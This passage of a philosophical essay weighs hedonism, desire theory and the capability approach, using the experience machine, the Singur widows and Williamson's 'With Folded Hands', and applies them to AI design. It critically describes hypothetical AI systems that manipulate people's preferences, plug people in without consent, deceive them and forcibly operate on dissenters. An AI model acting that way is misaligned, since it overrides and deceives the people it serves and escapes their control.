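Rowland tested something closer to Lin's comparison. He told 81 people online that Boris would be equally happy in the machine and in reality, and 73 chose reality for him. Of the other eight, seven had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. One objection, made in the encyclopedia, is that Rowland did not give people the option of answering that the two lives were equally good. Rowland replies that he asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the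 73 said the choice made no difference.

In *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*, Weijers and Nicholls (2018) raise a more serious difficulty, which they call the freebie problem. If you are 95% confident that hedonism is true, and Boris loses nothing by living in reality, you should still choose reality for him, because it has a 5% chance of being better for him and almost no chance of being worse. Even people who are nearly sure that hedonism is true would then give the same answer as its opponents. People considering Lin's argument can in principle set this aside and ask which life is actually better, rather than which is the safer choice, but Weijers and Nicholls doubt that free goods leave readers' judgment unaffected.

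Rowland suggests an explanation that fits most of these results: many people think both pleasure and reality are good for us, but that pleasure matters more. They choose reality when it doesn't mean giving up pleasure and hesitate when it means giving up a lot, and very few would leave the machine for a prison cell. If he is right, the experiments undermine Nozick's expectation that people would confidently refuse the machine, but they do not support the hedonist claim that reality has no value in itself.

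### Hedonist replies

Hedonists can grant that Ruth's life seems better than Clara's and try to explain the impression away. The British philosopher Roger Crisp has suggested that evolution gave us a concern for honesty and real achievement because this concern helped our ancestors survive. People who cared about honesty were harder to deceive, and those who valued accomplishment became better hunters and won a larger share of the food. We might then feel that honesty and achievement are good in themselves even if only pleasure is.

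Bramble is also a hedonist, but Crisp's explanation doesn't satisfy him. He asks how a useful desire for achievement became the belief that achievement benefits whoever has it, and which of our beliefs about wellbeing the same kind of explanation would discredit. The second question is harder for Crisp, because evolution presumably also shaped our enjoyment of food and sex and our conviction that pain is bad. Crisp therefore needs a further reason why his explanation discredits the value of friendship but not the value of pleasure.

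In another reply, *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, Crisp imagines a machine that connects everyone to a single virtual world, where they meet, make choices and face real difficulties. Climbing a virtual Kilimanjaro would take the same planning and skill as climbing the real one, and friendships there might be as deep as any outside. Crisp concludes that it is hard to see why being in the real world should matter, and calls Nozick's machine a distraction. Nozick had considered a shared illusion in his later book *The Examined Life* (1989) and still found it objectionable, though less so than a private one.

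Crisp is right that the original machine takes away several things at once, and that the loss of other people may matter more than the loss of physical surroundings. But this does little to defend hedonism. If a shared virtual world is better than a private one that feels just as good, friendship and achievement are good for people beyond the pleasure they bring. Crisp accepts that this would be the real objection to hedonism, and says philosophers made it long before Nozick.

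Bramble tries to show that a hedonist need not recommend the machine. He suggests that the pleasures of love may depend on subtleties of speech and expression that only a conscious companion can provide. He admits that, for his argument to work, these pleasures would have to be worth more than everything else the machine could offer. The argument also conflicts with Nozick's stipulation that the machine could supply any experience, including the experience of being loved.

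### Mill's higher pleasures

John Stuart Mill faced a similar complaint in *Utilitarianism* (1861) from critics who said that a theory on which only pleasure is good was fit for pigs. He answered that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. One pleasure is higher than another if almost everyone who knows both prefers it and would not give it up for any amount of the other. Mill thought that people who knew both kinds would choose the pleasures of thought, feeling and imagination over those of the body, so he held that it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied".

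Mill's distinction between higher and lower pleasures gives a hedonist some reason to reject a life of idle contentment. But Nozick complained that nobody had explained how much higher the higher pleasures are, or whether enough of the lower ones could outweigh them. An older objection is that the distinction takes Mill outside hedonism. On Crisp's definition, a hedonist must hold that pleasure is good only because it is pleasant. If philosophy is better for Socrates because he finds it more pleasant, Mill is back to comparing amounts of pleasure. If it is better because it is noble or exercises his mind, something other than pleasantness is making his life better.

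Mill's defenders can reply that pleasantness may come in kinds that can't be measured on a common scale, just as no number of mild headaches need add up to agony. Mill remains a hedonist on that reading, but he has no answer to the experience machine, which can give its user everything Socrates felt in his best conversations. To prefer the real Socrates, Mill would have to say that thinking is better than seeming to think. He came close to saying this when he attributed people's refusal to sink into a lower form of life to their sense of dignity. That view is attractive, but it values what people are and do as well as what they feel, so it is no longer hedonism.

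Fred Feldman's truth-adjusted hedonism has the same problem. It holds that a pleasure is worth more when the person is pleased about something true. This ranks Ruth above Clara, but only by counting a fact that neither of them can feel.

### Desire theory and the machine

Desire theory seems to explain more easily what is wrong with life in the machine, since most people want real friends and real achievements, and the machine supplies neither. Nozick rejected this explanation. He thought we want contact with reality because it is important, and that it would be important even if we did not want it.

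In *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism* (2017), Lowe and Stenberg argue that if the machine is a serious problem for hedonism, it is also one for desire theory. Their first objection closely follows the familiar one against hedonism. Some people want only good experiences and do not care whether they are real. Desire theory implies that the machine offers these people the best life available, just as hedonism implies that it does for everyone. Bramble notes that when we meet such people, we tend to think they are mistaken about their own good, not just that their tastes differ from ours.

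The second objection is that desire theory may imply that people should *form* a desire to plug in. Suppose Tom has ten strong desires about the real world, and life is likely to fulfil six of them. If he could come to want only the experiences that the machine provides, all his desires would be fulfilled. Under a theory that measures his good by the share of his desires that are fulfilled, it seems he should make the change and plug in, even though he now finds the idea repellent.

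A desire theorist can answer that Tom's present desires about his life as a whole should decide the matter, much as Parfit said of the drug addict. Desire theory then no longer advises Tom to enter the machine, but it still advises this for someone who has never cared about reality, or whose circumstances have taught him not to. A desire theorist can consistently accept that the machine is best for such a person, but can then hardly use it to refute hedonism, since a hedonist can just as consistently accept that it is best for everyone else too.

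### Maximising felt satisfaction

Suppose a system is designed to make people's lives feel as good as possible, and it can measure feelings perfectly. If a real friendship scores 8.0 and a simulated one scores 8.1, the system will replace the friend, because it gives reality no value of its own. The experiments suggest that many people would give up some contact with reality for a large gain in pleasure, but hardly anyone in Rowland's study treated reality as worthless. The system also has no reason to ask permission. In Weijers's 2018 survey, 58% thought staying out of the machine was best for them, but the system would connect them as readily as the other 42%, perhaps while they slept to avoid distressing them.

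Keeping people comfortable would be a different aim. The machine in Weijers's surveys includes grief and struggle, because a life without them might be less satisfying. The system could therefore give Nadia hard winters at the clinic and patients she fails to save, and she would feel that she had earned her successes. But she would lose her agency, since none of her efforts would affect another person. Even with Nozick's result machine, which does change the world, she would not be doing the work herself.

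A convinced hedonist would say that the system has made no mistake, and that people object only because evolution has taught them to care about things that do not matter in themselves. If the hedonist is wrong, the system would not find out. People in the tank believe that their friends are real, so they would report being delighted with them, and the system would record the policy as a success. To discover the loss, it would have to check whether the friends exist, which it has no reason to do if its target consists only of feelings.

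## Adapted preferences: the widows of Singur

Someone in the experience machine reports being content because the machine hides the truth from her. Poverty and custom can also lead people to say all is well when it is not. A year after the Bengal famine of 1943, researchers from the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health visited villagers at Singur, near Calcutta, and asked them to rate their own health. The Indian economist Amartya Sen discussed the answers in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum reports in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* that 45.6% of widowers called their health "ill" or "indifferent", but only 2.5% of widows did, and none of the widows chose "indifferent".

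Indian widows were an especially deprived group, often short of food and medical care. Sen thought they had come to accept their condition quietly, and he did not conclude that they were healthier. An official who sent doctors to the people who complained most would have overlooked the widows.

### What the survey can show

The survey is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (Lal and Seal 1949) presents the full results as a general study of health in the area, not as a test of whether deprived people adapt. The percentages record opinions, and the claim that the widows were really worse off rests on general knowledge about Indian widows. The widows and widowers probably also differed in age. *Caste, Culture, and the Status and Well-Being of Widows in India* (Jensen) gives figures for a later period, when about 55% of Indian women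 aged sixty and over were widows and about 15% of men were widowers, partly because husbands were six years older than their wives on average. Women therefore tend to lose their spouses earlier in life, and a younger group would have fewer complaints.

The answers also have several explanations. A widow may have felt well, or she may have felt ill and not wanted to tell a stranger. Nussbaum notes that oppressed women often say one thing in front of people with power over them and another to people they trust. *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (Sen 1987) reports a common observation that an Indian village woman asked about her own welfare may answer by describing her family's.

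Later evidence on Sen's general claim is mixed. In Indian surveys, people in Kerala, where life expectancy is high, report far more illness than people in Bihar, where it is low. Sen would expect this, although Kerala's people are also older and see more doctors. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (2017) identifies one published test of his view on Indian data, by Subramanian and colleagues (2009). They found that poorer and less educated Indians tended to report worse health, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that deprivation generally keeps people from complaining. Sen's evidence that women were deprived is much stronger, because it doesn't rely on self-reports. He calculated in 1987 that India would have had about 30 million more women if its ratio of women to men had matched Africa's.

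If Sen was right about the widows, the survey counts against measuring wellbeing by asking people how they are. It does not directly refute desire theory, because the interviewers asked about health, not desires. *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* uses the usual definition of desire fulfilment, on which a widow who wants to be healthy but is anaemic has an unfulfilled desire, even if she tells the interviewer she is well. The survey becomes a problem for desire theory only if the widows had stopped wanting better health.

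### Sour grapes

The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster used the fable of the fox and the grapes to explain how people stop wanting what they can't have. The fox can't reach the grapes, so he decides that they are sour. Wanting something he knows is out of reach causes him a discomfort that psychologists call cognitive dissonance. As LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains, he then loses the desire through a process of which he is not conscious. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster treats this process as a blind causal mechanism. A Buddhist who trains himself to give up craving may end up wanting just as little, but he has chosen to change.

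Elster also distinguished adaptation from learning. Someone who tries both town and country and then settles on the town has learned something, and the preference will probably last. Someone who prefers the town while living there and the country after moving has merely adapted. Elster suggested that if a woman wants to stay at home and is free to leave, we can rule out adaptation, because necessity cannot have shaped her wish.

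Nussbaum thinks Elster's suspicion of adapted preferences is too broad. Children who want to fly like birds give up the idea and are probably better off, and a short man who stops hoping to play professional basketball has not been wronged. Elster was more concerned with people under feudalism who did not aspire to political equality. Nussbaum argues that Elster needs an account of what people have a right to expect to explain why their resignation is worse than the short man's.

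His account is also too narrow for many of the cases that concern Sen. It explains why people, like the fox, stop wanting something they once wanted, but some women have never had reason to want more. In Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme taught them about health and their rights. Afterwards they were much more discontented and protested to the local authorities, but they were pleased with the changes and would not have gone back. If the government had judged the programme by the women's satisfaction with their circumstances, it might have concluded that the programme had failed.

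### Counting only informed desires

Desire theorists can reply that only some desires count. The economist John Harsanyi held that a person's own preferences are the ultimate test of what is good for them, but he distinguished the manifest preferences that show in people's behaviour from their true preferences. True preferences are those people would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. James Griffin, in *Well-Being* (1986), similarly counted only desires that people form by appreciating what the desired thing is like. Peter Railton asked what a fully informed version of a person would want her ordinary self to want.

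These proposals work well when a person lacks information. A widow who thinks everyone is as tired as she is would probably want iron tablets once a doctor explained her anaemia. The proposals work less well when the person already knows the facts. Jayamma, whom Nussbaum interviewed, worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. She knew this but accepted it as the way things were, and it did not occur to her that anyone was wronging her.

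Harsanyi could say that Jayamma was not in the right state of mind for a rational choice. But if that state of mind has to include self-respect and freedom from fear, his procedure already contains a view about how people should live. Nussbaum illustrates the difficulty with videos made by SEWA, an Indian organisation of self-employed women, which show poor women learning new kinds of work and give viewers the confidence to try it themselves. Other videos could teach women to hide indoors or put up with violence. We call only the SEWA kind a correction because we already value self-respect.

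Richard Brandt tried to avoid this by keeping values out. In his "cognitive psychotherapy", a person reflects repeatedly on the facts, without evaluative language or pressure from authority, and only the desires that survive this count as rational. Brandt expected this to remove attitudes that people absorb from their culture rather than from experience, such as an aversion to marrying someone of another race. Nussbaum answers that a child might also need to be taught to love free speech or to hate cruelty, so the method would remove those attitudes too.

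A desire theorist can admit that some values enter the procedure and still insist that nothing is good for a person unless she would want it at the end. This view is reasonable, but it has moved a long way towards objective-list theory. Griffin himself moved most of the way there, and thought informed people would generally value accomplishment, understanding, enjoyment, close relationships and the freedom to run their own lives. His view is also hard to apply. Nobody can observe what an idealised Jayamma would want, so whoever sets the target has to guess.

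### The capability approach

Sen proposed starting from what people can actually do and be. He uses "functionings" for the things people do or are, such as being well nourished or taking part in community life. A capability is the real freedom to achieve a functioning. A monk who fasts beside a full larder may be as thin as a famine victim, but only the monk has the capability to be well nourished. In Singur, researchers using this approach would measure the widows' nutrition and find out whether they could see a doctor, as well as asking how they felt, because an underfed person, Sen wrote, is deprived "no matter what the utility metrics say".

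Sen also distinguished wellbeing from agency, because people pursue goals besides their own good. Nadia, the young doctor, might go to the hill clinic for her patients' sake even if the shop were better for her. Sen would then count her success as an agent separately from how well her life went.

Capabilities such as literacy and good health differ in kind and have no obvious common scale. Sen has declined to fix a list, preferring to leave the choice to public discussion. Nussbaum lists ten, including life, bodily health, bodily integrity, practical reason and control over one's environment. She intends the list as a minimum that every constitution should guarantee, and a government cannot make up for denying people one item by giving them more of another. Maximising requires a single total, so her list is a poor target for a maximiser, although some AI researchers have devised formal measures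 of how many options a person has.

### Who writes the list

The usual objection to such lists is that they are paternalistic, because they substitute a Chicago philosopher's ideas about how to live for those of women in Andhra Pradesh. Nussbaum first replies that governments should secure capabilities and leave functionings to the individual, so a woman with enough food remains free to fast. She also denies that leaving preferences alone is neutral. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that laws and institutions help to create people's preferences, so those preferences cannot by themselves justify the laws. For example, women's low expectations do not justify a wage system that leads them to expect less.

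These replies reduce the paternalism but do not remove it, since someone must still decide which freedoms to secure. Serene Khader is more cautious in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She treats a preference as suspect if it conflicts with basic flourishing, arose in conditions that hinder flourishing, and seems likely to change under better conditions and after reflection. For her, suspicion is only a reason to start a conversation, in which outsiders may find that they have misunderstood. She thinks many women who seem to accept deprivation are giving up one good to protect another, and have kept their autonomy and self-respect.

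Sen helps explain this by describing a household as a mixture of cooperation and conflict, in which the person who would fare worse if the arrangement broke down tends to get a worse deal within it. Suppose a widow lives with her son's family and has nowhere else to go. She may eat last without complaint to keep her place in the house, even though she still cares about food. A campaign to make her want more would do little for her and might get her thrown out. A pension or land in her own name would immediately improve her bargaining position.

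Khader's approach works best where aid workers have time to listen and are willing to be wrong. It gives less guidance when a woman has talked with them, has better options and still wants what they think is bad for her. Respect for her autonomy is then a strong reason to leave her alone, whatever the list implies about her good.

### Goods that leave people cold

Railton's objection concerns wellbeing itself, not interference. He argued that what is good for a person must have some connection with what she would find attractive, at least if she were rational and informed. He thought that denying this would give us an intolerably alienated conception of her good. Suppose a man receives an excellent education, understands everything he is taught and remains bored by it for the rest of his life. If knowledge is good for people whether or not they care about it, his life is better in that respect,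 but the knowledge doesn't seem to benefit him.

The objection has force for knowledge, art and other goods that seem pointless without some interest in them, but it is a much weaker reason not to treat the widows of Singur. Railton asks what a person would care about if she were informed and rational, so a cure could still benefit a widow who is now indifferent to her anaemia. But the objection makes it hard to disregard desires altogether, as objective-list theory seems to allow.

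Nussbaum tries to avoid both dangers by giving desire a limited role. She thinks it matters that the women of Andhra Pradesh welcomed the changes once they had lived with them, just as it mattered to Mill that people who have known both liberty and its absence prefer liberty. Their approval is good evidence because they could compare two ways of life. It would be much weaker evidence if the programme had been designed to produce approval. People can also come to approve of worse lives, and someone who controls their experiences can make this more likely.

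### When the optimiser can change the preferences

Elster saw that unlimited adaptation would make preference satisfaction an empty goal, because if people came to want whatever they got, every policy would satisfy them equally well. A powerful optimiser faces a less extreme version of this problem. It can change the world to fit people's preferences or change their preferences to fit the world, and the second is often easier.

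AI researchers usually describe a machine's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the machine takes an action, which leads to a new state and earns a reward, and the machine tries to collect the largest total reward. The rule that assigns rewards stays fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Micah Carroll and colleagues, 2024) replaces this single rule with a family of rules, *R*θ, where θ stands for a person's current preferences. The machine's actions can change θ, so the same event may be worth a lot under the person's old preferences and nothing under the new ones.

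Suppose a widow named Kamala has a health score of 3 on a scale from 0 to 10, and her standard for acceptable health is 8. Her satisfaction each year is 10 minus the amount by which her health falls short of her standard. An automated welfare service can pay for a clinic, which would raise her health to 5, 6 and then 7 over three years. Talking to the doctors would also raise her standard to 9 from the second year onward. Or the service can send her daily messages saying that aches are natural at her age, which would leave her health at 3 but lower her standard to 5 in the first year and 3 after that. The table gives the three-year totals.

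| Preferences used to judge each year | Clinic | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Initial (her standard before the service acts) | 7 + 8 + 9 = 24 | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 |
| Moment by moment (her standard that year) | 7 + 7 + 8 = 22 | 8 + 10 + 10 = 28 |
| Final (her standard at the end) | 6 + 7 + 8 = 21 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |

Only Kamala's initial preferences favour the clinic. If the service always used initial preferences, it would protect people from future manipulation, but it would also preserve the effects of past deprivation. Suppose Kamala has already adapted and starts with a standard of 3. Leaving her alone scores 30 on all three measures. If the clinic raises her standard to 8, 9 and 9, as before, it scores 30 by her initial preferences, 22 moment by moment and 21 by her final ones. No measure favours treating her, and any cost would count against it.

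A more cautious service might act only if the result would be at least as good as doing nothing by every standard Kamala could come to hold. The clinic passes this test, since it beats doing nothing by 21 to 12 on a standard of 9 and ties with it on a standard of 3. But if the walk to the clinic lowers her score by one point a year, the clinic loses by 27 to 30 on the standard of 3, and the service must leave her ill. Carroll and colleagues found the same kind of trade-off more generally. They compared eight natural definitions of what it means for a machine to be aligned with a person whose preferences change, and concluded that each may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or be too risk-averse to use. They also argue that current training methods may reward questionable influence. Experiments on chatbots trained on users' approval have since made this concern more concrete.

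A capability target avoids the mistake in Kamala's case because her health is 7 with the clinic and 3 with the messages, whatever she thinks of it. The messages also damage her autonomy more than the doctors' advice does. The doctors can tell her exactly why they are advising her, but the messages would probably stop working if she learned that the service sent them because they were cheaper than treatment. Openness does not make every influence acceptable, but requiring it rules out influence that depends on the person not noticing it.

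### Preferences in the design of AI

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of Carroll's co-authors, made the best-known case for building AI around preferences in *Human Compatible* (2019). He proposed that machines should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from human behaviour. He means preferences about how a whole life goes, not passing wishes, so his proposal is less crude than giving people whatever they click on.

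In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, Tasioulas (2022) traces the appeal of such proposals to an "optimizing mindset" that computer scientists share with economists. *The Role of the Arts and Humanities in Thinking about Artificial Intelligence* (Blog of the APA, 2022) gives Russell as an example, and compares AI scientists to the craftsmen who, according to Plato, overestimated how much their expertise could explain. Tasioulas recommends a "humanistic" ethics instead, in which there are many values that cannot be reduced to one, how people reach a decision matters as well as the result, and people take part in pursuing their own good. On this view, the service would treat Kamala badly if it arranged everything without involving her, even if it guessed her preferences correctly.

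In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that a ranking of options leaves out the reasons behind it, so it cannot distinguish Jayamma's acceptance of low pay from a considered choice to earn less. They also note that standard rational choice theory requires preferences to be consistent but not acceptable. They want AI systems to follow standards that suit their social roles, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected have negotiated. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), by Joe Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and others, calls for richer models of value that separate people's lasting concerns from their fleeting preferences.

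The best argument for following preferences is that it guards against imposed values. A company that gave its system a list of human goods could shape the lives of hundreds of millions of people who had no say in the list. A system that follows preferences leaves the nun in her convent and the boxer in the ring. Russell's machine also has a reason to ask people before acting and to let them switch it off, because it is uncertain about what they want. Nussbaum accepts much of this, and holds that a person's reaching out for something has a dignity of its own.

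This is a good argument for giving people a say, but not for maximising the satisfaction of their preferences. A system with that goal can get around the safeguard by changing what people want. A right of refusal is harder to get around. If Kamala can turn down both the clinic and the messages, and the service gains nothing by changing her mind, her preferences limit what it may do to her without becoming a target for it to maximise. Negotiated standards could include such a right, but Sen's work on households shows that people with little to fall back on tend to accept poor terms, and that those who have learned to expect little may not ask for more. The widows of Singur would need food, medical care and some independence before they could bargain on equal terms over what a machine should do for them.

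## Protection from every harm: With Folded Hands

A machine that could not rely on what people say they want might try to protect them from harm instead. The American writer Jack Williamson took this idea to its extreme in *With Folded Hands*, a novelette published in *Astounding Science Fiction* (1947) and later in Moskowitz's anthology *Doorway Into Time* (1966). Its robots, the humanoids, obey one rule, the Prime Directive: "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". They have no greed or malice, and nobody uses them for private ends.

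### How the protection grows

Underhill sells clumsy household androids in the small town of Two Rivers. The humanoids open a showroom there, offer every home a free trial and ask people to sign over their property in return for complete service. Underhill's wife, Aurora, accepts a trial while he is at work and loves it because the humanoid cleans the house, cooks a magnificent dinner and does her hair. Meanwhile, a customer returns her android, one of his salesmen quits because he no longer needs a job, and the bank refuses Underhill another loan.

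The humanoids then start to remove risk. They take over the driving. They take away Aurora's kitchen knives and sewing needles and her son's football and skates, and Underhill finds his tools in a pile for disposal. When he bitterly suggests a set of wooden blocks, a humanoid explains that wood is dangerously hard and can splinter, and offers him plastic ones. They also remove sweets, because the slightest excess weight shortens life, and novels, because they describe unhappy people in dangerous situations.

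The humanoids take away work as well as risk. They staff the bank, drive the lorries and even open the doors in Underhill's house, which no longer have knobs. His daughter Gay has always dreamed of being a great musician, but she gives up the violin. Nobody has forbidden it, but she has realised that she will never play as well as the humanoids who teach her.

Underhill learns where this leads from Aurora's lodger, Sledge, who designed the humanoids. One of Sledge's discoveries had caused a war that ruined his planet. He therefore built machines that no politician could turn into weapons, with a central brain that resists every attempt to change its purpose. He believed he had ended war and poverty until a stranger tried to kill him. He then set out to learn why anyone would hate the humanoids, and found people sitting idle in splendid houses. The humanoids had banned science because laboratories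 are dangerous, and scholarship was pointless because the humanoids could answer any question. They had also put every means of suicide out of reach.

Finally, the humanoids remove people's discontent with drugs, hypnosis and brain surgery. Sledge and Underhill try to destroy the central brain and fail, and Sledge, close to death, accepts the humanoids' care. After an operation, he no longer remembers inventing them and cheerfully says they are wonderful, whoever invented them. The humanoids claim to have removed a brain tumour. On the way home, Underhill is so frightened that he tells his humanoid driver he is perfectly happy and needs no operation.

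Safety, comfort and reported happiness would each justify some of these steps and rule out others.

| What the humanoids do | Safety | Comfort | Reported happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook, clean and open doors | Only where the task is risky | Yes | Yes, while people enjoy it |
| Ban driving, knives, sport and laboratories | Yes | Only if the bans prevent more strain and risk than they cause frustration | No, because people complain |
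| Take away sweets | Yes | No | No |
| Operate on the discontented | Only on people who endanger themselves or others | Yes, because it ends their frustration | Yes |

The Prime Directive also requires the humanoids to obey, but they put protection first. Underhill asks for doorknobs and does not get them. A machine that aimed to satisfy people's preferences would have fitted them. It would have operated on Sledge only if it counted the preferences he had *after* the surgery, as the welfare service did with Kamala when it sent her messages instead of treating her.

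Underhill's lie would satisfy a machine that aimed only at reported happiness, but a machine that could read his feelings would detect his terror and have a reason to operate on him. A more accurate measure of happiness would therefore make things worse for him, because the problem is what the humanoids are willing to do to increase happiness.

### Comfort and pleasure

Comfort matters more than the story suggests. Someone in severe pain can attend to little else, and someone who spends her day carrying water has little time left for anything she would choose to do. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a woman on a small desert island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. She makes decisions all day, but all of them are about how to stay alive. A machine that caged the animal would give her the chance to do something else with her life.

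The Hungarian-born economist Tibor Scitovsky tried to explain why comfort disappoints people who have plenty of it. In *The Cultural and Aesthetic Roots of The Joyless Economy*, Di Giovinazzo (2022) traces Scitovsky's interest in boredom to childhood summers on his family's estate. He ran wild in the countryside while the adults, cut off from their usual pastimes, were "too bored to enjoy their laziness". In *The Joyless Economy* (1976), Scitovsky accepted that economic growth relieves poverty but thought it also left rich societies bored and dissatisfied.

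Scitovsky based his explanation on the psychology of arousal, or how strongly a person is stimulated. Reason's review *The Joyless Economy* (1977) points out that animals and people often disturb their own rest because they want stimulation, whereas psychologists had once supposed that an animal acts to get rid of a disturbance, such as hunger, and then rests until the next one. The best level of arousal is therefore above zero. Displeasure can come from too much stimulation, which is painful, or too little, which is boring, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *What Do Consumers Really Want?* For Scitovsky, comfort means being at the best level, while pleasure comes from a *change* in level. The summary in the Social Science Library compares comfort to speed and pleasure to acceleration.

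Suppose arousal runs from 0 to 10 and is best at 5. Discomfort is the distance from 5, and pleasure is how much that distance shrinks. A shepherd who comes in from a storm with his arousal at 9 and settles to 5 by the fire gets four units of pleasure. Someone who sits by the fire at 5 all day feels no discomfort, but no pleasure either. If robots then remove everything that might challenge him, he may sink to 2 and become uncomfortable from boredom. In this much simplified version of Scitovsky's account, removing strain can take away first a person's pleasure and then their comfort.

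The problem gets worse over time because stimulating activities such as playing music usually take training, while anyone can enjoy a soft chair. The University of Cassino's *Extra-economic motivations* describes stimulating activities as more demanding at first, with benefits that build up, whereas the effects of comfort soon fade. People who always choose comfort may never acquire the skills they need to enjoy the alternative. *Scitovsky Was Right…and There Is More* tests this idea using some goods as proxies for comfort and others for stimulation. It finds that the two have opposite effects on how well people rate their lives, as Scitovsky would expect. But the result depends on how well the chosen goods represent the two categories, and the paper only fails to reject the hypothesis, which is weaker than confirming it.

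Scitovsky gives even a hedonist a reason not to maximise comfort, but the humanoids could accept that reason and still control Underhill's life. They could give him regular storms and a fire to come home to, so that his arousal rose and fell pleasantly, and still refuse him a screwdriver. Anyone who objects to this must think it matters who runs his life.

### Four accounts of agency

John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument against paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that society may coerce a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, never just for that person's own good. If a man is about to step onto a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, the passer-by may warn him but must let him decide.

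Mill argues partly that people usually know their own circumstances best and that outsiders who interfere usually get it wrong. This is a good reason to distrust officials but a poor defence against the humanoids, who know far more than Underhill about bridges and nearly everything else. Mill gives another argument in chapter 3, where he calls individuality one of the elements of wellbeing. He thought that judgment, like a muscle, grows stronger only with use, and that a person who lets others plan his life needs no ability except an ape's talent for imitation. Mill admits that somebody might guide such a person along a good path and keep him "out of harm's way", but asks what he would then be worth as a human being. He also imagines automatons in human form that build houses, grow corn and say prayers, and concludes that exchanging even the imperfect people of his own day for them would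 be a considerable loss. Mill therefore treats agency as part of wellbeing and also as a means to it, since people discover what suits them by trying things.

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt compared two drug addicts. Both crave the drug and take it, but one hates his craving and the other is glad of it. The unwilling addict acts on a desire that he does not want to move him, so in a sense the will he acts on is not his own. Frankfurt used the word "wanton" for a creature that never cares which of its desires it acts on. A wanton can feel comfort and pain, but he did not count it as a person. On this account, agency is part of what makes someone a person, rather than a benefit that people receive or a means to one.

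Sledge is a serious problem for Frankfurt's view. After the operation he likes the humanoids and has no wish to feel otherwise, so he seems to identify fully with his desires. Frankfurt held that it does not matter how someone comes to identify with a desire. The philosopher John Christman disagreed, and proposed that a desire is a person's own only if she would not have resisted the process that produced it if she had attended to that process. Sledge had resisted the process for decades, so Christman's condition explains why his contentment is suspect. But the condition needs refinement, because a child may resist the lessons that later make her independent.

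In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz described an autonomous person as part author of her own life. This requires the mental abilities to plan, independence from coercion and manipulation, and an adequate range of options. The woman hunted by an animal lacks such a range because one terrible option overshadows the rest. Raz paired her with a man trapped for life in a pit with enough food. He can choose when to eat or whether to scratch his ear, but none of his choices matters much. The humanoids protect people from dangers like the animal but leave them with choices as trivial as the man's. Offering Underhill plastic blocks in a thousand colours would not give him an adequate range, because Raz cared about the variety and importance of the options, not how many there are. He considered autonomy part of wellbeing, at least in societies like ours, where people have to choose their own work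 and partners to do well. He thought it adds value to a life only when the person uses it to pursue something worthwhile.

Sen gave agency the most independent role, counting a person's success as an agent separately from her wellbeing. In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), he also distinguished between a person's goals being achieved and her achieving them herself. If the humanoids end hunger, a woman who has campaigned against hunger all her life gets what she wanted without playing any part in it. Sen thought that both kinds of success matter. Most campaigners would rightly put feeding people first, so the value of achieving the goal oneself cannot justify leaving anyone hungry.

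### Can a maximiser count agency?

A welfarist, who holds that only wellbeing matters in the end, can say that the humanoids have a bad theory of harm. Losing the violin harms Gay, and Aurora's tears are evidence that the service is failing. If Mill and Raz are right that agency is part of a good life, a competent welfare maximiser would count it towards the family's wellbeing. It would give them back their doorknobs and skates and let them make plenty of mistakes. It would also have to give their choices real effects, since staged decisions that change nothing would provide only the appearance of agency.

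This is a strong reply, and it probably deals with most of what is wrong in Two Rivers. But anything counted in a sum can be outweighed. Suppose a mountaineer with forty good years ahead of her wants to attempt a climb that has a 2% chance of killing her. The expected loss is 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 good years. If the climb is worth 0.3 good years to her, and deciding for herself is worth another 0.4, the total benefit is 0.7 and the maximiser stops her. If the risk is 1.5%, the expected loss is 0.6 and the maximiser lets her climb. Someone who thinks the decision belongs to her would say that it is hers, not the machine's, at either level of risk.

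The welfarist can answer that a machine that stopped people whenever it calculated that it should would make everyone feel watched, so a firm policy of leaving adults alone would produce more wellbeing. Mill defended liberty in much the same way, basing it on utility in the largest sense. This argument works well against open interference, but less well if the machine can act secretly, for example by faking a bad weather forecast, because a climber who never finds out will not feel watched. The story includes similar deception, since the humanoids lie to Underhill about Sledge's tumour.

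People who treat agency as a right also have to explain when others may override it. If a teenager wants to jump off a bridge because he has just lost his first girlfriend, few people think that respecting his agency means letting him. His age or state of mind might justify stopping him, but someone then has to judge which states of mind disqualify a choice. The humanoids defined those states very broadly, treating dislike of the Prime Directive as a symptom.

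### When the machines are better at everything

Suppose the humanoids returned the tools, stopped operating on people and let everyone take whatever risks they liked, but were still better than people at everything. Gay's problem would remain, because she gave up the violin although nobody had banned it.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a world in which technology has solved every practical problem. Losing paid work is only the first stage of what he calls redundancy, because technology could also remove the practical reasons for many hobbies. People exercise to stay healthy and study to learn things, but a drug could keep them fit and a device might put the knowledge into their brains. Bostrom thinks life could still be very good. People could feel immense pleasure, have richer experiences than we can, and do things for their own sake. They could also set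 themselves artificial purposes, and some purposes would remain because other people or traditions require a particular person to act. For example, a man who promised his dying father that he would tend the grave could not send a robot instead.

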